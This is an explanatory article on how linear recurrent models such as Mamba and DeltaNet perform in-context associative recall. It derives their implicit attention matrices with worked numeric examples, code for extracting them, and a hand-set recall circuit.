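# How Linear Recurrent Models Recall from Context: Circuit Analysis with Implicit Attention Matrices

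## What are linear recurrent models, and what does in-context recall ask of them?

A linear recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and stores information about earlier elements in a fixed-size array of numbers, called the state. At each step, the model updates the state by a rule that is linear in the state, so it can shrink or mix the old numbers and add new ones, but it never passes the old numbers through a nonlinear function. Linear attention, DeltaNet and state-space models such as Mamba belong to this class. These models are appealing for language modelling because the state stays the same size however long the text gets, so the memory and computation needed per step don't grow. They are known to be weak at in-context recall, which means using a pairing that appeared earlier in the same text (such as a name and a phone number) when half of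 the pair appears again.

### Attention and its growing cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of V entries. A lookup table maps each token to an embedding, a vector of D numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and a final linear map turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A typical layer has a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately, and a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) describes the output of most sequence mixers as a weighted sum over the positions of the sequence. Architectures differ in where the weights come from.

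In a transformer they come from softmax attention. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position t into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} w_{t\tau}\, v_\tau, \qquad w_{t\tau} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_\tau / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_\tau$ is large when query and key point the same way, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If one key matches much better than all the others, the output is close to that token's value. So attention is already a lookup device. The cost is that every new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A transformer therefore stores them in a cache that grows with the text, and the number of query-key comparisons over a whole text grows with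 the square of its length.

### The recurrent alternative

A state-space layer, the part of a Mamba-like model that carries the state from step to step, replaces the cache with two equations:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step t in one channel, meaning one coordinate of the vector that enters the layer. The channel's state $h_t$ is a list of N numbers. The decay $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains after the step. The write vector $B_t$ has N entries and sets where in the state the new input is written. The read vector $C_t$ also has N entries, and its dot product with the state gives the output $y_t$. In Mamba, the decay acts on each of the N numbers separately. At each step, all channels share the same read vector and, up to a scaling for each channel, the same write vector.

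In a small example, N = 2, the state starts empty and there is no decay. A step with input 5 and write vector (1, 0), followed by a step with input 7 and write vector (0, 1), leaves the state at (5, 7). The read vector (1, 0) then returns 5, and (0, 1) returns 7. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, the older entry would shrink and the state would be (4.5, 7). The write vector B acts as a key, the read vector C as a query, and the input x as a value. As in attention, the whole layer can be written as a matrix over time that multiplies the inputs, because the layer is linear in its state.

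A recurrent layer with 2,000 channels and N = 16 holds 32,000 numbers in memory whether it has read ten tokens or a million. An attention layer that stores a key and a value of 2,000 numbers each per token holds 40,000 after ten tokens and four billion after a million. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) describe a tradeoff in which attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as good as its compression, which is also why a fixed-size state limits recall.

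### "Selective", and the Mamba block

Earlier state-space models such as S4 applied the same A, B and C at every step. A layer of that kind can delay its input or smear it out over time, but it has no means of treating an important token differently from filler. Gu and Dao made B, C and a step size Δ functions of the current input, and "selective" refers to this dependence on the input. The decay follows from the step size: $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t a)$, where a is a learned negative number, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The step size also scales what the layer writes. When Δ is close to zero, the old state survives almost whole and the current token leaves hardly a trace. A large Δ wipes the state and writes the current token in its place. In the simplest case, with N = 1, the layer reduces to

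$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, a form familiar from older recurrent networks.

Gu and Dao tested the change on Selective Copying, a task in which a model must reproduce tokens scattered at random among filler. In otherwise identical Mamba blocks, a non-selective S4 layer reached 56.4% accuracy and the selective layer reached 99.8%. Without the rest of the block, the accuracies were 18.3% and 97.0%, so most of the gain comes from selectivity.

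The state-space layer sits inside a larger unit, the Mamba block, which a model stacks many times:

```
input → input projection → short convolution → state-space layer → (×) → output projection → output
                 └─────────────────────── gate ─────────────────────┘
```

The input projection is a learned matrix that widens the vector at each position (Gu and Dao double it) and produces two copies, one for each branch. On the main branch, a short convolution replaces each position's vector with a learned weighted sum of that vector and the few before it, channel by channel; the window is four tokens by default. A smooth nonlinearity called SiLU follows. Then comes the state-space layer. The side branch, also after a SiLU, serves as a gate: the block multiplies the two branches number by number, so that the gate can pass or suppress each channel of the output. The output projection brings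 the result back to width D. In the notation of Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, with u for the input to the block,

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(W_x u)), \quad \hat{z} = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_z u), \quad \mathrm{out} = W_o\,(\mathrm{SSM}(\hat{x}) \odot \hat{z})$$

The order of these steps matters for recall because the block computes B, C and Δ from $\hat{x}$, after the convolution, so the write vector at a given token can depend on the tokens just before it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which describes the same steps for the successor Mamba-2, treats the output of the convolution as a local memory that the state update then uses.

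### Associative recall

Researchers study in-context recall with a stripped-down task. Associative recall (AR) lists key-value pairs, then gives one of the keys and asks for its value. With letters as keys and digits as values:

```
A 4 B 7 C 2 B
```

The correct next token is 7. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) puts many queries into one sequence, at varying positions:

```
A 4 B 7 C 2 B 9 5 A 1 C
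```

Here the correct outputs are 7 at the second B, 4 at the second A and 2 at the second C. Only these three outputs count. The digits 9, 5 and 1 are padding. In Koren and colleagues' version, half of the vocabulary serves as keys and half as values, no key occurs twice in the list, and padding is drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They write $N_f$ for the number of pairs, or facts, in the context, so $N_f = 3$ in this example.

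In-context recall requires two things of a recurrent layer. First, the state has to store all the pairs so that each can be retrieved without the others, because nothing indicates which pair a later query will need. Second, the model has to combine each key with its value before or during the write, because the two sit at different positions. If a layer computed both the write vector and the stored content from the token 7 alone, it would store 7 under a vector derived from 7 instead of B, and the query B would not retrieve it.

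A transformer can do much of the work of recall after the query arrives, because its cache still contains every token. A recurrent model has to organize the information in its state before it receives the query.

### Why anyone cares about such a small task

Much of the interest in recall from context goes back to a measurement on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues pretrained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared attention with gated convolutions, a family of cheaper sequence mixers that includes Hyena, H3 and RWKV. Gated convolutions combine long filters, which stay fixed after training, with element-by-element multiplication. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.1 points higher than that of attention. The researchers then isolated the tokens that complete a word pair already present in the same text, excluding pairs common enough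 in the training data for a model to have memorised them. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

At 360 million parameters, for example, Hyena's perplexity on these recall tokens was 3.83, compared with 1.98 for attention, while on all other tokens the two were nearly equal, at 10.75 and 10.62. Even an attention model with only 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

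The 82% is an average over widely differing architectures (at 360 million parameters, recall explained all of the gap for RWKV and about two thirds for H3), and it relies on repeated word pairs as a rough proxy for recall. Mamba, which appeared in the same month, was not tested, and its selective layer lacks the fixed filters that Arora and colleagues blamed for the gap. The figure is therefore a historical reason to take recall seriously, but weak evidence about the size of Mamba's own deficit.

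MQAR replaced the older form of AR because gated convolutions could solve that task but still struggled with real text. The older task had one query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention with a width of 64 solved it at every sequence length from 64 to 512. The gated convolutions stayed below 90% accuracy unless their width was at least the sequence length.

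A similar caution applies to one of Mamba's best-known early results. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer model on a recall task at length 256, and it then solved sequences of a million tokens perfectly. But the vocabulary had only 16 entries, and they explain that the model succeeded by remembering the relevant token and ignoring everything in between. The result shows that the model can retain information over long sequences, but doesn't show that it can keep many pairs apart.

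### Circuits and induction heads

Accuracy on MQAR shows that a model can recall, but not how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, usually by analyzing circuits. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a network as a graph of computations and defines a circuit as a subgraph made up of features and the weights that connect them. A recall circuit, then, is the set of weights and operations that binds a key to its value, matches a query to the key and returns the value.

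The best-studied circuit of this kind is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in transformers. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. The circuit uses two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. In the example above, the position of the first 7 therefore holds information about B. When B appears again, the induction head in the later layer forms a query from B, finds the position that holds matching information, and raises the score of the token at that position, which is 7.

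Attention needs two layers because it faces the same obstacle as a recurrent layer. In a single attention layer, the key at the position of 7 depends only on 7 and its position, so it contains no information about B. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. In a Mamba block, by contrast, the short convolution can do the local copying before the state-space layer does the long-range matching.

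Olsson and colleagues described their evidence that induction heads matter in practice as causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added a causal test in somewhat larger models by zeroing the output of every induction head while the models learned synthetic token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, which suggests that it did not rely on induction heads alone. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. In theoretical work on a minimal task and a modified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context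 Learning*, 2025).

### Recall from context and facts in the weights

An induction head works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. By contrast, a model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" draws on weights learned in training, which stay the same for every prompt. To return 7 for B, a model must get the answer from the current context, which a recurrent layer holds only in its state.

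Retrieval from context and recall of stored knowledge can emerge at different depths in the same network. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) cut off the language model Qwen3.5-9B after each of its 32 layers in turn and tested the layers that remained. Scores on knowledge benchmarks rose gradually with depth, while retrieval from a list of eight key-value pairs in the prompt stayed at chance and then jumped at a single attention layer. With 24 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score above chance but only 47% of its knowledge score. The exact depths are rough because the final read-out may fail on vectors from the middle of the network, but the two curves have quite different shapes.

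Qwen3.5 is also typical of today's models with linear recurrent layers because it mixes them with attention. It has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, while IBM's Granite-4.0-H, which Zeng and colleagues also studied, combines 36 Mamba-2 layers with four attention layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. It lists five that mix recurrent layers with some form of attention (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen3.8 models) and none that relies on recurrent layers alone.

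## How is a state-space layer rewritten as a matrix over time?

A recurrent layer is linear in its state, so the weight of an early input in a late output is a product of known coefficients. The implicit attention matrix is a table of these products, with one row per output and one column per input.

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this matrix for Mamba to interpret trained models. Two months later, Dao and Gu (2024) published the same matrix form in *Transformers are SSMs*, aiming to compute the layer faster.

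### Unrolling the recurrence

Take a single channel whose state starts at zero. Inserting each step of $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ into the next gives

$$h_1 = B_1 x_1$$
$$h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$$
$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

An input enters through the write vector of its own step and then passes through the decay of every later step. ($A_1$ never appears, because there is nothing to decay yet.) Reading the state with $C_t$ turns this into a weighted sum over inputs:

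$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \alpha(t,\tau)\, x_\tau, \qquad \alpha(t,\tau) = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{\tau+1})\,B_\tau$$

On the diagonal, where τ = t, the product of decays is empty, so the entry is $C_t B_t$. Above the diagonal, where τ > t, all entries are zero because an output cannot depend on later inputs. Row t lists the weight of each input in the output at time t, and column τ lists the weight of the input at time τ in each output.

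The layer, written compactly as y = αx, is a linear map only while the coefficients in α stay fixed. Mamba computes A, B and C from the input, so changing one token changes the entries of α as well as the values they multiply. The matrix is exact for the text it was computed from, but it has to be recomputed for any other text.

Older state-space models such as S4 can also be written as a matrix, but their coefficients are constant. Each entry is $C A^{t-\tau} B$, which depends only on the distance between the two positions and is the same for every text. In the conference version of their paper, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) classify architectures by whether these weights depend on the input. S4 and Hyena mix positions with fixed weights, whereas Mamba's layer computes the weights between different positions from the data, as attention does.

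### A three-step example

Suppose that the state is a single number (N = 1), the decays are $A_2 = 0.5$ and $A_3 = 0.8$, the write coefficients are B = (1, 2, 1) and the read coefficients are C = (1, 1, 3). The entries of the third row are 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.2, then 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 4.8, and finally 3 × 1 = 3. The full matrix is

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 4.8 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

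For the input (1, 0, 2), the recurrence runs as follows:

| Step | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.4 | 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 |

The third row of the matrix gives the same result without any state: 1.2 × 1 + 4.8 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 7.2.

The largest weight in that row, 4.8, applies to the second input, but that input is zero, so it contributes nothing to the output. Each matrix entry is a weight, and a token's contribution is that weight times its input. Similarly, a large weight in a transformer's attention map has little effect when the value vector is tiny.

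### Mamba-1: one matrix per channel

In the original Mamba, now often called Mamba-1, each of the N numbers in a channel's state has its own negative decay rate $a_m$. If B now stands for the write vector before the step size Δ scales it, the entry becomes

$$\alpha(t,\tau) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_t[m]\; \exp\!\Big(a_m \sum_{k=\tau+1}^{t} \Delta_k\Big)\; \Delta_\tau B_\tau[m]$$

Ali and colleagues read this as a query $C_t$, a key $\Delta_\tau B_\tau$ and a history term between them, which shrinks as the step sizes of the intervening tokens add up. Mamba passes the raw step size through softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. To simplify the interpretation, they propose approximating softplus with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In the simplified formula, a token with a negative raw step size writes nothing to the state and doesn't decay what the state already holds.

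A layer's channels share the same keys and queries, so their matrices differ only through their step sizes and decay rates. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model, has 384 channels per layer, while DeiT-Tiny, a transformer of similar size, has three attention heads. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the example of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024. The block doubles the width, so one text yields 48 × 2,048 = 98,304 matrices. That is too many to inspect by eye, so any picture of "the" attention of a Mamba-1 layer involves choosing channels or averaging over them.

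Because the numbers in the state decay at separate rates, a query and a key that do not match at first can match later. For example, with N = 2, a read vector (1, 1) and a write vector (1, −1) have a dot product of 0, so an immediate read returns nothing. If the two numbers in the state decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step, the weight is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after one step and 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 after two. In Mamba-1, whether a token can retrieve an earlier one therefore depends on both the dot product of C and B and the distance between the tokens, and a greater distance can strengthen the match as well as weaken it.

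### Mamba-2: a decay mask and a table of matches

Mamba-2 removes this complication by giving all N numbers in the state the same decay $a_t$ at each step. The decays then come out of the sum:

$$\alpha(t,\tau) = (a_t\, a_{t-1} \cdots a_{\tau+1})\,(C_t \cdot B_\tau)$$

The matrix for the whole text is $\alpha = L \odot (C B^\top)$, where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $CB^\top$ holds the dot product of every read vector with every write vector. L is the decay mask. Below the diagonal, its entry in row t and column τ is the product of the decays from τ+1 to t. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. The three-step example has this form, since its state is a single number. The third row of its mask is (0.4, 0.8, 1) and the third row of its $CB^\top$ is (3, 6, 3), so their entrywise product is again (1.2, 4.8, 3).

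Mamba-2 also groups its channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and all channels in a head share one matrix. Dao and Gu describe Mamba-1 as having a head size of 1. A layer with 2,048 channels and a head size of 64 would have 32 matrices, few enough for a person to inspect. In the standard design, the heads in a layer also share B and C, so they differ in their step sizes, decay masks and inputs. Dao and Gu compared several ways of sharing these vectors between heads and found that this one, inherited from Mamba-1, worked best.

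The expression $(L \odot CB^\top)x$ is masked attention without the softmax, where C is the query, B is the key and the layer's input x is the value. Dao and Gu call this correspondence structured state-space duality. The same function can be computed by a recurrence, which takes compute proportional to the length of the text, or by multiplying by an explicit matrix, which takes compute proportional to the square of the length. They also suggest that the mask replaces the position codes that tell a transformer where each token is. The mask measures distance by decay, which depends on the text, so a single token with a decay factor near zero cuts off everything before it, however close.

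If every decay equals 1, the mask contains only ones on and below the diagonal, and the layer is plain linear attention. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes it as $(QK^\top \odot M)V$, where M is the mask and the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The final state is then an unweighted sum of writes, which does not depend on the order of the context as long as the keys and values stay the same (*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, 2026).

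### DeltaNet: how a second write erases the first

Linear attention handles changing facts poorly because it adds a key's new value to the old one instead of replacing it. If a text assigns the value 4 to a key and later assigns 7 to the same key, querying that key returns 11. With a decay factor of 0.9 between the writes, the query returns 10.6, still far from the correct value of 7.

DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed and Yang and colleagues later scaled to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, first reads what the state currently returns for the key and then writes only the difference:

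$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of all channels in a head, with one row per channel, and $\beta_t$ is a write strength between 0 and 1. The update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value that the state returns for $k_t$ and the value that it ought to return. Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives

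$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets plays the part of the decay, except that it shrinks the state only along the direction of the current key and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. DeltaNet therefore fits the general formula, with $q_t$ as the read vector and $\beta_\tau k_\tau$ as the write vector:

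$$\alpha(t,\tau) = q_t^\top\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\cdots(I - \beta_{\tau+1}k_{\tau+1}k_{\tau+1}^\top)\;\beta_\tau k_\tau$$

Now let the layer write to a key k of length one at step 1 and to the same key at step 2, with $\beta_2 = 1$. Every entry of column 1 from the second row down contains the product

$$(I - kk^\top)\,k = k - k\,(k^\top k) = k - k = 0$$

So the entire column is zero below the diagonal, whatever the later queries are. The first write has gone, and the query returns 7.

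When the write strength β is below 1, the first write keeps a fraction 1 − β of its weight. Equivalently, each write multiplies the error by 1 − β (*One Token, Many Lessons*, 2026). *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) notes that standard implementations scale keys to length one but compute β with a sigmoid, which approaches 1 without reaching it, so complete erasure is an idealization. At β = 0.95, for example, 5% of the old weight remains.

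Partly overlapping keys are a harder case, because the delta rule makes the latest write exact but changes what it returns for older, similar keys. For example, suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, are written in that order with values 4 and 7 and β = 1. The query (0.6, 0.8) then returns exactly 7. For the query (1, 0), the formula gives weights of 0.64 and 0.6, so the result is 0.64 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.76 instead of 4. Linear attention would have returned 9.4 for (0.6, 0.8) and 8.2 for (1, 0).

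There is a trap here for anyone who wants to plot the matrix. Yang and colleagues show that DeltaNet's output also equals $(QK^\top \odot M)U$, in which U contains corrected values, meaning the differences that the layer actually wrote. That looks just like linear attention, but its weights apply to the corrections and not to the tokens' own values. In the example, this matrix would show weights of 1 and 0.6 for the query (1, 0), with no sign that the second write had weakened the first. The weights on the original values follow from a formula in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), here for a text processed in one piece from an empty state:

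$$\alpha = (QK^\top \odot M)\,T, \qquad T = \big(I + \mathrm{tril}(\mathrm{diag}(\beta)\,KK^\top, -1)\big)^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)$$

The operation tril(·, −1) keeps only the entries strictly below the diagonal, which are the overlaps between each key and the keys before it. If no two keys overlap, T reduces to the write strengths, and the two matrices differ only by that scaling.

Newer layers combine overwriting with decay. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a single number $a_t$ at each step before it applies the delta rule, so its matrix is DeltaNet's matrix multiplied entry by entry by Mamba-2's decay mask. *ReWY* (2026) covers both layers with one recurrence that has separate gates for decay, erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates erasing from writing in the layer itself and describes Kimi Delta Attention as a variant with channel-wise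 decay. All of these layers keep the general formula for the matrix entry and change only how the decay and the write vector are computed.

### What sets the matrix apart from softmax attention

Unlike softmax weights, the entries in a row need not sum to 1, and they can be negative. The third row of the three-step example sums to 9. An entry is negative when the decayed write vector and the read vector point in opposing directions, so the layer subtracts the earlier input from its output. In *Differential Mamba*, Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) tried to cancel noise by subtracting one state-space layer's output from another's, a technique that works for attention. Because the row sums are not fixed, the two outputs had no common scale, and they had to add a normalization step.

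Leaving out normalization is a design choice. Early forms of linear attention divided each output by the sum of its weights, but later work dropped the division because it could make the computation numerically unstable, according to Yang and colleagues. Dao and Gu tried a similar term in Mamba-2 and found too little benefit to keep it.

Without an exponential, the weights are also less sharp. If a query has a dot product of 5 with one key and 1 with another, softmax without score scaling weights the keys about 55 to 1, while linear attention weights them 5 to 1. Schneider and colleagues hypothesize that this is one reason Mamba spreads more weight over irrelevant tokens than transformers do.

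The fixed size of the state limits the matrix in another way. Consider the entries that connect inputs up to some step s with outputs from step s onwards. Everything that passes from the one group to the other has to go through the N numbers of $h_s$, so each entry splits into two factors of N numbers each:

$$\alpha(t,\tau) = \big(C_t A_t \cdots A_{s+1}\big)\,\big(A_s \cdots A_{\tau+1} B_\tau\big)$$

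The left factor depends only on the output time and the right one only on the input time. The block is therefore a matrix with N columns times a matrix with N rows, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most N. In the three-step example, N is 1, and within the first two columns, row 3 (1.2, 4.8) is 2.4 times row 2 (0.5, 2). Dao and Gu prove the bound for every block on or below the diagonal. They also note the converse, known from earlier mathematics, that any lower triangular matrix that satisfies this bound is the matrix of some state-space model with N numbers in its state, provided that the decays may be full matrices.

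This limits recall. Suppose eight key-value pairs are followed by eight queries, one for each pair. If each query puts weight only on its own value, the eight query rows of the matrix are linearly independent, so the state needs at least eight numbers per channel. A recurrent layer with a smaller state can only produce approximate matches. Softmax attention does not have this limit because the exponential can turn scores from short key vectors into a full-rank matrix.

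*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong when there are more keys than dimensions. Three keys of length one lie in a plane, and the first is the sum of the other two. The correct answers are No for the first key and Yes for the others. Because the layer reads its state linearly, the score for the first key is always the sum of the other two scores. If both of those favour Yes, the first does too, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong under any update rule. Linear attention gets two wrong, and DeltaNet with suitable gates gets one wrong. A sharp enough softmax would get all three right.

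The low rank does, however, allow faster computation. Dao and Gu's algorithm cuts the text into chunks, multiplies by the small square blocks on the diagonal as in attention, and handles the rest by passing the state from chunk to chunk. They report that it runs two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's optimized code. People therefore need to build the full matrix only when they want to inspect it.

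### Looking at the matrix: Mamba-130m beside Pythia-160m

Ali and colleagues were the first to use the matrix for interpretability. In one test, they compared maps from Mamba-130m, a language model with 130 million parameters, with attention maps from Pythia-160m, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text dataset, the Pile. The passages came from LAMBADA, a dataset that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The maps cover the first 64 tokens, at layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network.

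Ali and colleagues judge the two sets of maps similar. In both models, deeper layers connect more distant tokens, and some maps concentrate on particular parts of the input. This was an informative first look inside Mamba, because it was not obvious that a recurrent layer would produce anything resembling an attention map.

The way Ali and colleagues prepared the maps limits what the resemblance between Mamba and Pythia can show. They plotted the softmax weights for Pythia, but for Mamba they took the absolute value of each entry and rescaled the results to a range from 0 to 1. Since a causal matrix has zeros above the diagonal, rescaling a whole map amounts to dividing by its largest absolute value. A row with the entries −3, 1 and 2 would then be brightest at the −3, which marks an input that the layer subtracts. A channel whose weights are all tiny would look as active as one that dominates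 the output. Ali and colleagues describe a related effect in which some columns in the maps look diffuse but have little activity in practice. The comparison, which is visual and covers small models, supports the claim that Mamba's layers combine information across long distances. It cannot show that these layers perform the same operation as the heads in Pythia, or that the bright entries caused any prediction.

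### Computing the matrix from a forward pass

Extracting the matrix requires no training and no approximation. For one head of a Mamba-2 layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text and record the inputs x of the state-space layer, the step sizes Δ, the vectors B and C, and the layer's output y before the gate.
2. Multiply each step size by the learned negative number a. This gives the logarithm of the decay at each step.
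3. Form the running sum of these logarithms. The product of the decays from τ+1 to t is the exponential of the sum at t minus the sum at τ.
4. Set everything above the diagonal to zero, and multiply entry by entry with the dot products of C and the scaled B.
5. Multiply the matrix by the recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded output.

In code, with T tokens and P channels in the head:

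```
# dt: (T,)   B, C: (T, N)   x, y: (T, P)   a, skip: numbers
s    = cumsum(dt * a)                      # running sum of log decays
diff = s[:, None] - s[None, :]             # row t, column tau
L    = exp(where(tau <= t, diff, -inf))    # decay mask
M    = L * (C @ (dt[:, None] * B).T)       # implicit attention matrix
# check: M @ x + skip * x equals y, up to rounding
```

Dao and Gu's published code builds the mask the same way. Masking before the exponential matters because the differences above the diagonal are positive, and their exponentials could overflow.

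The two basic equations leave out the "skip" term in the last line. Mamba adds each input, times a learned weight, straight to the output at the same position. Pitorro and Treviso account for this by adding the weight to the diagonal. If someone omits the weight, the check in step 5 will fail, and they will underestimate or overestimate how much each token draws on itself.

For Mamba-1, the same steps apply to each channel separately. Each of the N numbers in a channel's state has its own decay rate and therefore its own mask, and the channel's matrix is the sum of the N resulting matrices. For DeltaNet, the formula with T replaces steps 2 to 4.

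The size of the matrices can become a problem, and Ali and colleagues name it as a main limitation of the approach. Each matrix has as many entries as the square of the text length, so a text of 4,000 tokens gives 16 million entries per matrix, and more than a trillion over all 98,304 channels of the 370-million-parameter model. For studying recall, though, the query's row is often enough, because it should have a large entry where the layer stored the answer. Computing this row takes only one pass backwards over the text. In the three-step example, multiplying $C_3 = 3$ by $B_3$ gives the third entry, 3. Multiplying $C_3$ by the decay 0.8 gives 2.4, and multiplying that by $B_2 = 2$ gives the second entry, 4.8. The next decay reduces 2.4 to 1.2, and multiplying by $B_1 = 1$ gives the first entry, 1.2. The same method works for DeltaNet, where each decay is a matrix.

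The inputs recorded in step 1 have already passed through the short convolution, so column τ represents a blend of up to four tokens ending at τ. A large entry in that column may therefore reflect the token before τ as much as the one at τ. Zimerman and colleagues, whose work Schneider and colleagues build on, extended the matrix to include the convolution, the gate and most of the rest of the block.

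## What circuit would match a key to its value exactly?

The short convolution blends neighbouring tokens in each column of the implicit attention matrix. It also puts a key and its value into the same vector, which a single layer needs for exact recall. Koren and colleagues show this with a one-layer model whose weights they set by hand. The model solves associative recall without error as long as a few conditions hold, but it needs an enormous state.

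### Setting the weights by hand

The model is a Mamba layer reduced to its linear parts. Koren and colleagues leave out the gate, the nonlinearities, the step sizes and the normalization, and they set every decay to 1. What remains is linear attention behind a short convolution. The embedding width D and the state size N both equal the vocabulary size V. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns each token into a one-hot vector $x_t$, a list of V numbers with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.
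2. The input projection stacks two copies of this vector, which gives 2V channels.
3. The convolution spans two tokens. It keeps only the previous token in the upper copy and only the current token in the lower one, so the layer's input is the pair $\hat{x}_t = (x_{t-1};\, x_t)$.
4. The write vector takes the upper half of the pair, $B_t = x_{t-1}$.
5. The read vector takes the lower half, $C_t = x_t$.
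6. The output projection keeps the lower half of whatever the layer reads from its state, and the embedding matrix, applied in reverse, turns it into one score per token.

Without decay, the state is a plain sum of writes, $h_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \hat{x}_\tau B_\tau^\top$. Multiplying it by the read vector gives

$$h_t C_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \hat{x}_\tau\,(B_\tau \cdot C_t) = \sum_{\tau \le t} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\tau-1} \\ x_\tau \end{pmatrix} \langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$$

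and the output projection drops the upper half:

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, \langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$$

The entry of the implicit attention matrix is therefore $\alpha(t,\tau) = \langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$. It equals 1 when the token just before τ is the same as the token at t, and 0 otherwise. The layer finds the earlier occurrences of the current token and returns the tokens that followed them.

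### One sequence, with and without the shift

Take the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, counting positions from 0. A letter or digit in the last two columns stands for its one-hot vector:

| Position | Token | Pair after the convolution | Write vector | Read vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (–, A) | – | A |
| 1 | 6 | (A, 6) | A | 6 |
| 2 | B | (6, B) | 6 | B |
| 3 | 3 | (B, 3) | B | 3 |
| 4 | C | (3, C) | 3 | C |
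| 5 | 7 | (C, 7) | C | 7 |
| 6 | B | (7, B) | 7 | B |

At position 6 the read vector is B. The only write vector equal to B is the one at position 3, so the last row of the matrix is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The layer returns the token at position 3, which happens to be the digit 3. All other rows are zero, because no other token in the sequence has occurred before. The whole computation fits in a few lines:

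```
x    = one_hot("A6B3C7B")      # row t is the vector of token t
prev = shift_down(x)           # row t is the vector of token t-1
M    = tril(x @ prev.T)        # implicit attention matrix
y    = M @ x                   # y[6] is the one-hot vector of 3
```

Now remove the shift, so that the convolution passes the current token in both halves. The write vector at each position becomes the token itself, and the last row changes to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). It picks out the two B's. Their sum gives B a score of 2 and every digit a score of 0, so the layer returns the key instead of the value. The match is as sharp as before, but it falls one position too early. (Trained models do little better without the convolution: in Koren and colleagues' ablation, they could only guess among the values in the context.)

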